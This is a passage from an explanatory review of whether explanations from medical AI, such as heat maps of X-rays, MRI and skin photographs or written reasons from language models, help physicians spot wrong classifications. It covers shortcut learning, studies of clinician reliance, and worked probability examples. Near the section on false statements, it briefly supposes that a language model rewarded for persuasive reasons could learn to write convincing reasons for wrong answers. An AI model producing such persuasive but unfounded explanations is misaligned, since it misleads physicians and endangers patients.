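DeGrave and colleagues removed the markers by retraining the models on the central 75% of each X-ray, but accuracy at the new site didn't improve. They think this is probably because the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a model that lost one could use another. A developer's assurance that the markers are gone should therefore not reassure a physician much. Better data did help. Models trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period scored 0.80 on the outside test, while those trained on the Spanish dataset scored 0.70 with about 20 times as many images.

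Some shortcuts also still work at a new hospital. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray almost perfectly at either site. Part of the remaining 0.76 may therefore reflect the patient's sex, which the physician already knows. Chest drains are a more dangerous example. Zech and colleagues warn that a model for collapsed lungs may learn to detect the drain used to treat them. Such a model could score well in every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain yet.

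### Skin lesions

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried to make programs that judge photographs of skin lesions more interpretable. According to HealthITAnalytics, they paired each of five classifiers with an image generator, which altered photographs until that classifier rated the lesion as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then examined the altered images and identified what had changed.

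The classifiers relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists also use, and partly on features with no medical relevance, including traces of how the photograph was taken. The method could separate the two, which a heat map could not have done, but it depends on dermatologists being able to see and name the change.

DeGrave recounts a simpler experiment in which researchers ran a skin cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe on lesions before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use. The ink affected the classifier's output. Surgeons mark lesions they already find suspicious, so the ink is a shortcut like the chest drain.

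### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some models perform almost as well in a new setting. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found mostly small losses in performance. The AUC of a model that distinguished Covid-19 from influenza on chest CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a commercial prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies are too few to show how common shortcuts are, but they are evidence against assuming that every model has a bad one.

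*NeuroPlast* (2026) reports larger losses. A pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. A skin cancer model trained in Vienna fell from 81.7% to 65.2% in Barcelona, where it detected only 18.6% of melanomas.

These figures measure how much accuracy the models lost at the new sites, but finding out why, including whether the models used shortcuts, takes further investigation. The pneumonia model still had an AUC of 0.949 at the new sites, so it ranked patients well, but it labelled too many healthy ones as sick. Resetting the threshold for "pneumonia" might recover much of the lost accuracy.

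Developers can also look for problems in their data before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software that checks large X-ray collections and picks out images for people to review. The paper warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that nobody expects

DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they looked at any heat maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied inspectors who have no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to sort hands by age group. Other models learned from a striped pattern or a blurred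 background. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model predict the matching class more than 85% of the time.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but an inspector who looked only at X-rays without a tag would have had no reason to suspect one. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

The heat maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these models' maps of tagged hands scored 0.46 to 0.61 against a picture showing only the tag, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on it. Such unfaithful maps could lead even a physician with perfect judgement to reject a sound model.

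On untagged hands, the maps from sound and tag-reliant models did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about such differences, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But a physician has only one model, and without a sound version to compare it with, she can't tell that its maps are unusual, let alone that a tag is the reason.

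Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had no warning about shortcuts, the median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 |
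| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked, because no group clearly rejected the shortcut model. That is a little harsh, since people who saw heat maps or concept scores became less willing to recommend it, while those who saw no explanation did not. Still, a median rating of 3 means indecision, and an undecided hospital may buy the model anyway. Among people who did get a warning, only those with concept scores rejected the shortcut model, with a median of 2.

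Physicians know more about X-rays than these people needed to know about dogs, and they would recognise a hospital tag as irrelevant. Medical knowledge is less help in judging whether a blur or a scanner setting is relevant. Zech and colleagues' network separated emergency patients from ward patients at Mount Sinai without error. Only when they went through images by hand did they discover that the emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted.

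### Signals that nobody can see

Networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays and other scans. DeGrave knows of no physicians who have done this, and researchers who looked for the cause found no clear one. In *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) searched for the signals that networks use to infer traits such as race, age and sex. According to the summary on Stanford's website, the signals they found account for about 15% of the networks' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

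If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, a model could use race as a shortcut, and its heat map might still highlight only the lungs. A model could use the hospital in the same way. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them. The hospital's traces may come from the scanner, the image processing or the file compression, and they cover the lungs as well as the corners. A faithful map over the lower right lung could therefore come from a model that responds to the make of the scanner.

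Software can find some of these signals without anyone seeing them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses programs that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a program can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The programs found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, this method can only detect shortcuts based on properties that someone thought to test for.

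### Odd determinants that carry information

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an informative determinant. Staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a portable scan is some evidence that a patient is seriously ill. A model that raises the probability of pneumonia for portable scans may be right to do so. Similarly, DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a model might infer from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have Covid-19, and that this shortcut "is not wrong per se".

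The physician already knows that her patient is old and confined to bed. If she combines this knowledge with a label based on the same facts, she counts them twice. The determinant is informative about the disease but adds nothing to what she knows.

Other odd determinants could be discoveries. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for ophthalmologists, and in a follow-up study hand-designed features accounted for only part of this ability. Images evidently contain information that medicine has not described. A physician who calls a determinant irrelevant can usually mean only that she knows of no connection. Testing in hospitals with different equipment and practices would help to distinguish discoveries from accidents of the data, but chest drains would remain predictive there too.

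### From one explanation to the next hospital

A physician who finds the determinants sensible has learned something about the model that affects what she should expect from it elsewhere. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut, and both kinds are right 90% of the time at the hospital that developed them. At a new hospital, the sound model is right 85% of the time and the shortcut model 60%. Before she sees any explanation, she should expect an accuracy of 72.5% there, the average of the two.

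Suppose the sound model gives a sensible explanation for 90% of patients and the shortcut model for 30%. The sound model is then three times as likely to give a sensible explanation, so seeing one raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 75%. The expected accuracy at the new hospital becomes 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 79%.

| What she has seen | Chance that the model is sound | Expected accuracy at home | Expected accuracy elsewhere |
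|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 90% | 72.5% |
| One sensible explanation | 75% | 90% | 79% |
| One senseless explanation | 12.5% | 90% | 63% |

The figure for home never moves, because both kinds of model are equally accurate there. (Whether the explanation helps her pick out the wrong labels among her patients at home is a separate calculation.)

More explanations help if she picks the patients at random. Three sensible ones would raise the chance of a sound model to 96%. If a developer picks three attractive heat maps out of a hundred, they give almost no evidence that the model is sound, since nearly any shortcut model could produce three. DeGrave found that several groups had published one to three heat maps for their Covid-19 models without noting any shortcut, although their training data had the flaw described above. Joseph Janizek, who led the audit with DeGrave, told the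 Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the shortcut model produces a sensible-looking map for only 30% of patients. If the shortcut is a trace of the scanner that covers the whole image, that figure might be 90%, the same as for the other model. A sensible-looking map would then be equally likely from either model, so seeing one would leave the expected accuracy at 72.5%.

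A small local test can be better evidence than an explanation. Suppose the new hospital runs the model on 20 of its own X-rays with known diagnoses, and the model labels 17 correctly. That result is about 20 times as probable if the model is sound as if it isn't, so the chance that the model is sound rises to 95% and its expected accuracy to 84%. After a few hundred such cases, the hospital would know the model's average accuracy there well enough that sensible explanations could hardly change the estimate.

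So inspection adds most in cases that validation doesn't cover: at a hospital with no labelled cases, for a disease so rare that 20 cases would take years to collect, or when treatment will change because of the model's own predictions. It can also help with future patients. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, found that their model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a more recent group of patients. No hospital can test a model on next year's patients, but a physician who knows that the model relies on the make of the scanner can ask for the model to be retested when the hospital replaces its equipment.

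## Whether a sensible explanation makes a classification more likely to be true

Sensible explanations can raise a physician's expectations of a model at a new hospital. At her own hospital, where she knows that 80% of the model's "pneumonia" labels are correct, she usually wants to know whether her current patient's label is one of the wrong ones.

Inspecting the explanation works like a diagnostic test, except that it tests the label instead of the patient. The explanation passes if she judges that what it cites is relevant and true, and otherwise it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations pass for 85% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones. For 1,000 labels, the results would be:

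| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation passes | 680 | 120 | 85% |
| Explanation fails | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All labels | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A pass is about 1.4 times as common with correct labels as with wrong ones, so it raises the probability that the label is correct only from 80% to 85%. A failure is about 2.7 times as common with wrong labels as with correct ones, so it lowers the probability from 80% to 60%. If passes were equally common with correct and wrong labels, the probability would stay at 80%.

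To measure real pass rates, researchers need physicians who inspect explanations without knowing which labels are correct.

### When the inspection changes the treatment

A treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. Suppose it is 70% for this patient. The physician would already treat at 80%, the probability before she sees the explanation, so her decision doesn't change if the explanation passes and the probability rises to 85%. If it fails, the probability drops to 60%, and she would hold off or, more likely, order another test.

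Holding off on treating the 200 patients whose explanations fail does more good than harm, even though 120 of them have pneumonia. A threshold of 70% implies that treating a patient who doesn't have the disease does 7/3 as much harm as treating one who has it does good. If treating a patient with pneumonia gains 3 points and treating one without it loses 7, treating everybody gains 800 × 3 − 200 × 7 = 1,000 points. Treating only the patients whose explanations pass gains 680 × 3 − 120 × 7 = 1,200.

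She would treat regardless of what the inspection showed if her threshold were below 60%, and would never treat on this evidence if it were above 85%. Antibiotics for ordinary pneumonia are fairly safe, so the real threshold may well be below 60%. Inspection would matter more before a risky treatment, such as surgery.

Calculations like this one depend on assumptions about what each outcome is worth. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) warns that such an analysis of past cases doesn't show that patients would do better, and that showing this requires a study of new patients.

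### What the model's confidence already shows

Inspecting a model's explanation is worth a physician's time only if it helps her judge whether the classification is true better than the model's confidence score alone would. It may not help, even when the inspection's pass rates look good.

Suppose the model is highly confident in 600 of the 1,000 labels, of which 560 are correct, and all 600 explanations pass. It has low confidence in the other 400, of which 240 are correct. Half of the explanations in this second group pass, 120 for correct labels and 80 for wrong ones. In total, explanations pass for 680 of the 800 correct labels and 120 of the 200 wrong ones, as in the table.

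But if a physician can see the confidence score, the explanation tells her nothing more about whether the label is correct. Explanations fail only for low-confidence labels, and 60% of those labels are correct whether the explanation passes or fails. If she used the table without the score, she would give a low-confidence label whose explanation passes an 85% chance of being correct, when she should give it 60%.

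A confidence score also needs to be checked for calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, labels with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. *Benchmarking CNNs* notes that studies of brain tumour classifiers rarely report standard measures of calibration. Without them, a physician may not know how far to trust the score or whether an explanation could improve on it.

### A direct test in rectal cancer

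*Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's labels are more likely to be correct when its explanations are sensible, and whether the explanations help identify correct labels beyond what the model's confidence already shows. The model predicted whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes, using an MRI scan and 18 clinical items, such as age, tumour markers in the blood and node size. All the patients had surgery, and the pathology results provided the correct labels. The final test used 100 patients.

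The explanations were attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to each part of its input. A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years' experience, scored the maps together without seeing the pathology results. A map got the best score if the attention was mainly around the pelvic lymph nodes, where physicians look for spread, and the worst if most of it was elsewhere. Of the 100 maps, 18 got the best score and 38 got the worst.

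The experts ranked all 18 clinical items by relevance, and the researchers compared this ranking with the model's ranking for each patient. The average agreement was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.03 for the scans and −0.03 for the clinical items, both indistinguishable from zero. If inspection had worked as well as in the invented example, the correlation would have been about 0.28 for a model this accurate. With 100 patients, chance seldom shifts a correlation by more than 0.2, so the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.28.

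The model's uncertainty was more useful for judging whether a prediction was correct. The researchers ran the model 100 times per patient on shifted or mirrored versions of the scan and measured how much its predicted probability varied. They converted this variation into an uncertainty score with a formula fitted to 60 other patients. The score correlated with correctness at −0.30, so uncertain predictions were wrong more often. When they added the experts' agreement scores to the formula, the correlation was −0.28.

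The model separated patients with and without spread better when it was most certain, with an AUC of 0.97 for the 20 least uncertain predictions and 0.68 for all 100. When the formula included the agreement scores, the AUC varied less between groups, from 0.68 to 0.79. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that convincing explanations could do more harm than good by leading physicians to rely on uncertain predictions.

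It is safer to conclude that the experts' judgement added nothing here than that it made the formula worse. There were only sixty patients, and two extra inputs give a formula more chances to fit accidental patterns.

The study covered one hospital, one model and one explanation method. The model was right for only 60 of the 100 patients, while always answering "no spread" would have been right for 57. Such a weak model may seldom be right for reasons an expert would recognise, so the study had little chance of finding that sensible maps go with correct classifications. The labels used to judge the model were also imperfect, because surgeons hadn't removed the nodes at the sides of the pelvis in 46 of the test patients, and the researchers counted those nodes as free of cancer.

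A correlation near zero doesn't show which step in the physician's inference failed. The maps may have misrepresented what the model used. But even faithful maps might have failed in this task, because a model can use the right nodes and still be wrong when a metastasis is too small to show on a scan or inflammation has enlarged a healthy node.

### Brain tumours and knees

More accurate models give a somewhat better result. Jin and colleagues tested whether plausible heat maps go with correct labels, using models that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low or high grade from MRI scans. A program scored each map by how much of its colour fell inside the tumour, giving more weight to the types of MRI image that mattered most to the model's accuracy. For 12 of 16 heat map methods, the scores for correct and wrong labels differed by more than chance would explain.

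A larger evaluation by Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, repeated the test with five new models that were right about 89% of the time. This time correct labels had significantly more plausible maps for only 6 of the 16 methods. Some of the results were:

| Method | Median score, correct labels | Median score, wrong labels | Correlation with the model's probability |
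|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| DeepLift | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Occlusion and Feature Ablation cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. The other three work backwards through the network from its output.

Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would help a physician spot errors, because the scores for correct and wrong labels largely overlapped. That standard is too strict, since many useful blood tests give overlapping results for sick and healthy people. With Occlusion, more than half of the wrong labels would fail any cut-off set between the two median scores, compared with fewer than half of the correct ones, so a failure would be evidence of an error.

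It's less clear that a physician could use this evidence. The study had only about 39 wrong labels, all from five similar models run on the same 74 patients. High-grade tumours also got more plausible maps than low-grade ones, whether or not the label was correct. When the researchers allowed for this, only Occlusion and Feature Ablation still separated correct from wrong labels, and only when the label was "high grade". Occlusion also took almost half an hour to produce one map.

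The two methods that separated the labels best also tracked the model's own probability most closely, so they may have detected little except low confidence, as in the invented example of the 600 and 400 labels. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that heat maps can reveal information the model already contains, such as its probability, which a clinician can read from the output. They also note that Saporta and colleagues found that plausibility rose with the model's probability on chest X-rays.

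A second task was to detect tears in the meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage. None of the 12 methods tested produced more plausible maps for correct labels than for incorrect ones. But the maps were also unfaithful, since removing the regions they rated highest harmed the models' performance no more than removing random regions. The knee results therefore can't show whether faithful maps would have helped identify the errors.

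On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM was among the most faithful methods by the removal test and Occlusion was clearly less faithful, but Occlusion was much better at separating correct labels from wrong ones. Evidently, a map can be faithful without being good for identifying wrong labels.

Physicians would also have to agree on which explanations are sensible. The six neurosurgeons in the first study rated the same maps very differently, with an agreement score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the later study the score was 0.53, still below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require. A map whose rating depends on which physician reviews it can't be strong evidence about whether the label is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise observes that judgements of language models' explanations depend on the reader's expertise, and that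 comparing an explanation with a single reference ignores other valid explanations.

### Why plausibility is a poor goal

Developers often choose heat map methods by how plausible the maps look. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) argues against this practice. It reports that 68 of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that measured the quality of a new explanation method used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

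The core of the argument is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose a physician either accepts the model's label or replaces it with her own diagnosis, and decides by how plausible the explanation is. Let A be the model's accuracy, H her own, and q the share of labels she accepts. If plausibility has nothing to do with correctness, the accuracy of the two together is

qA + (1 − q)H.

This combined accuracy is a weighted average of A and H, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the model is right 80% of the time, the physician is right 75% of the time, and she accepts 80% of the model's labels, their combined accuracy is 79%. It would be 80% if she accepted every label without looking at the explanations.

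The physician and model can be more accurate together than either is alone only if she accepts correct labels more often than wrong ones. Suppose that in the first example she accepts every label whose explanation passes and diagnoses the other 200 of the 1,000 patients herself. Of the 800 labels she accepts, 680 are correct. If she is right about 75% of the patients she diagnoses, that adds 150 correct diagnoses, for a total accuracy of 83%.

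The proof assumes her accuracy is the same whether or not the explanation fails. In practice, the explanation may fail in cases that are also difficult for her. If she were right for only 55% of those 200 patients, her overall accuracy would fall to 79%, and inspecting the explanations would have made her diagnoses worse. The paper also acknowledges that real physicians don't simply choose between the model's answer and their own.

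A misleading explanation is a plausible explanation for a wrong label. Across the 16 methods, those with more plausible maps on average also produced a larger share of misleading ones. For example, a developer choosing by appearance would prefer Guided Grad-CAM to Occlusion, and the physician would then get maps that cover the tumour almost as well when the label is wrong as when it is right.

At one point the paper overstates the result of the group's earlier evaluation, saying it found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and wrong predictions. Six methods in that evaluation did show a difference on brain tumours. The difference was small enough to leave many misleading maps, so the paper's argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

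Some evidence suggests that plausible heat maps persuade physicians to agree with a model. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 MRI scans, with access to the model's label and a heat map. They rated the plausibility of each map from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.5 when their final decision matched the model's label and 3.8 when it didn't. The researchers conclude that plausible maps made agreement more likely, even after adjusting for the difficulty of each case. But surgeons who already agreed with the label may have rated its map more highly for that reason, and the adjustment doesn't rule this out.

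Jin's group advises using plausibility to catch errors rather than treating it as a goal. A developer following this advice would look for the method whose maps differ most in plausibility between correct and wrong labels, even if those maps looked less convincing on average.

### Faults in written reasons

Written reasons have worked better as a warning that a model's answer is wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on cases from the US medical licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 was told to list the possible diagnoses and then reason its way to one, and it was right 78% of the time. Two physicians checked 100 of the explanations for medical inaccuracies and false logic, without seeing the original case, the correct answer or whether GPT-4 had been right.

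They found faults in the explanations for 65% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. If an answer has a 78% chance of being correct, a fault in its explanation would lower that chance to about 50%, and an explanation without one would raise it to about 89%. This effect is stronger than in the invented example. Kayser and colleagues, who studied clinicians using explanations, also remark that explanations were less correct when the advice was wrong.

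The rate of faults among wrong answers is a rough estimate. If 78% of the 100 answers were correct, only about 22 were wrong, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 80%. The two reviewers also co-wrote the study. And the comparison didn't include a measure of confidence, such as how often GPT-4 would give the same answer if asked again. If the faults mostly appeared in answers that GPT-4 would have changed on a second attempt, reading the explanation might tell a physician little more than asking twice would.

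Savage and colleagues hid the cases from the reviewers to imitate a physician who reads the model's interpretation without examining the patient. This probably weakened the check, because the reviewers could recognise a false claim about a disease but could not tell whether GPT-4 had invented a symptom or overlooked a test result.

The result is compatible with correct answers having lower ablation scores, because Savage's reviewers judged whether the reasons were true and sound, regardless of what had influenced the model.

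### Why a false statement reveals more than a misplaced colour

A correct diagnosis can usually be defended with true statements, but a wrong one is harder to defend because something about the patient often doesn't fit it. The explanation then has to misstate a fact, misapply medical knowledge, draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, or leave something out.

Unlike a valid deductive argument, a diagnostic argument can reach a false conclusion from true premises, because the same findings can fit more than one disease. This is one reason to expect some wrong answers to come with faultless explanations, as 35% of them did in Savage's study.

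A heat map that highlights a brain tumour shows at most that the tumour influenced the label. The physician judges the map by whether the highlighted area falls within the tumour's outline, so the same map fits a low-grade or a high-grade label equally well. The map can reveal that a model relied on something outside the tumour, but not that it relied on the tumour and got the grade wrong. If most of a good model's errors are of the second kind, its maps will usually look sensible even when its labels are wrong.

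*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the related point that people check such maps against prior knowledge that is independent of the model. The physician knows where the tumour is before she sees the map, but knowing its location doesn't help her decide whether the model graded it correctly.

Location should be more informative when the label itself claims that something is at a particular place. If a model reports a fracture and the map highlights one spot on a rib, the physician can look for a break there. She is then checking a fact about the patient, with the map as a pointer, and finding an unbroken rib would count against the label. (It wouldn't refute it, because the map may be unfaithful or the break hard to see.)

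Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can state reasons that a physician can check. "The tumour has an irregular edge, which suggests a high grade" contains one claim about the image and another about medicine, and the physician can check both. If the edge is smooth, the stated reason is false, and this should happen more often when the label is wrong than when it is correct.

That last step is a prediction about how models write, and training could undermine it. If developers reward a language model for giving reasons that readers find convincing, it may learn to write equally convincing reasons for wrong answers. Its explanations would then have fewer faults, but its answers would be no better. Similarly, choosing heat maps for plausibility favours maps that look good even when the label is wrong.

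### Newer language models

The pattern in Savage's study has exceptions. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a case in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but gave a wrong answer, and another in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. Two cases can't show how common either kind of exception is. Both kinds also occurred with GPT-4.

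A more serious difficulty is that newer models make fewer mistakes. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* analyses the errors of DeepSeek R1, which answered 93% of the paper's questions correctly. If its explanations contained faults at the same rates as GPT-4's, 65% for wrong answers and 18% for correct ones, finding a fault would lower the probability that an answer was correct from 93% to only 79%, and finding none would raise it to 97%. A physician might still order another test at 79%, but she would be mistaken to reject the answer outright.

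The kinds of error have changed too. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong responses from seven models, all about patients with symptoms of the stomach or bowel. Some of the results were:

| Model | Lacked medical knowledge | Ignored key clues | Misinterpreted key clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32.3% | 54.8% | not given |
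| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% |

These models are no longer current, but the stronger ones seldom failed for lack of medical knowledge. A reader who looks only for false claims about diseases would therefore probably miss most of their errors, because an explanation that ignores a clue may contain no false statements.

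The study sorted only wrong responses, so it can't show how often the models also ignored or misread clues when they reached a correct diagnosis. Without that rate, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and an overlooked clue might be weak evidence of error. But only someone who knows the patient's history can notice that a clue is missing, so a physician with the record open can apply a stricter test than Savage's reviewers could. How much stricter will be unknown until someone also counts the missing clues in correct answers.

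## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

Even if sensible explanations come with correct labels more often than with wrong ones, patients benefit only when physicians respond to the difference. Researchers test this by measuring how often clinicians accept a model's output when it is right and when it is wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

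Asking clinicians how much they trust the model can't replace these two counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding explanations raises a physician's acceptance of correct labels from 80% to 90% and of wrong labels from 50% to 70%. Each patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and the model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
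| Correct labels she accepts | 640 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong labels she accepts | 100 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Share of accepted labels that are correct | 86% | 84% |
| Patients she diagnoses correctly | 74% | 78% |

A physician who is shown explanations may accept more of a model's labels but become worse at telling the correct ones from the wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, her diagnoses can still improve because she agrees with it more often. But she would reach 80% accuracy by accepting every label without looking at anything.

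With a model that was right only half the time, the same changes in acceptance would lower her accuracy from 65% to 60%. Her accuracy would stay the same if the model were right two-thirds of the time. So whether a study finds that explanations help can depend on the share of wrong labels the researchers put into it, which may be very different from the model's real error rate.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, following the model is sensible even in the rare case when it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever is more likely to be right. That is a fairer way to judge a single decision, but to learn whether explanations help physicians tell correct labels from wrong ones, researchers still need to measure how often physicians accept each kind.

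### Heat maps, sentences, or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read them but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays online, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's label alone, the label with a heat map, the label with a written explanation, and the label with both. Every X-ray came with facts about the patient and one suggested finding, such as "pneumonia", which the participant rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

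The participants believed they were working with four different models, although one classifier had produced all the labels. The researchers picked the X-rays so that 70% of the labels were right. They doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants to keep people trying.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gave four cases:

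| Case | Model's label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | More correct |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct |
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct |

In one misleading case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. The radiologists had rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the model's label. In a revealing case, the model wrongly suggested collapsed lung tissue, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

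Written explanations alone led to overreliance. When the label was wrong, participants were right 7.3 percentage points less often with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less often than with a heat map alone. In the misleading cases, text alone made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong label than no explanation did.

The same readiness to agree helped in the confusing cases, where the label was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map alone and 5.7 points higher than with both. Across all cases, participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other kinds of explanation.

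The combination of text and heat map worked best in the convincing and revealing cases, where the explanation was about as good as the label. Across both, accuracy with the combination was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 4.3 points, but the comparison is unclear. The paper estimates 76.5% accuracy for text alone in these cases, so the combination would have reached about 84%.

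In the misleading and confusing cases, participants would generally have done better with no explanation. Heat maps lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination lowered it by 3.9 points, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Some of the study's results were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, but the advantage of the combination in the convincing and revealing cases remained significant.

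Correct explanations of wrong labels probably mislead people because the features they describe can be real. If a model labels a tumour as pneumonia and cites a dense patch, the physician looks for the patch, finds it and takes it as confirmation of the label. Kobayashi and colleagues had suspected this kind of harm in their study of rectal cancer but had not measured what physicians did with the explanations.

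Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because the gains and losses cancelled out. This result depends on the mix of cases. Wrong labels generally came with explanations that were much less correct, as a physician would want. But the researchers chose X-rays so that every level of explanation quality was well represented, and misleading explanations might be more or less common from a system in a hospital than in their sample.

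The participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although all the labels came from the same classifier. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes related research in which clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it anyway.

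The explanations also took time to read. Participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, which suggests they seldom investigated an explanation that looked wrong.

### Approving what they already agreed with

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in an earlier study, *Explainable AI for medical imaging*. They asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to assess a model that detects pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and the lung collapses. The participants saw the model's diagnosis and a heat map, plus four example images in half of the trials. They then decided whether to certify the model for similar images.

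They certified the model's output in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). Folke and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate trust. A certification was about 1.8 times as likely for a correct output as for a wrong one.

But the heat maps may have had little effect on these decisions. All of these cases came with a heat map, so the study did not measure certification without one, and adding the example images made no reliable difference. Most of the certifications followed the participants' own reading of the X-ray. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong output, they cited their agreement with the model as a reason.

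A physician who approves every label that matches her own diagnosis will accept correct labels more often than wrong ones, as long as she reads X-rays better than chance. But she can do this from her own diagnosis alone. The explanation helps only if it changes her mind when she would otherwise have misjudged the label.

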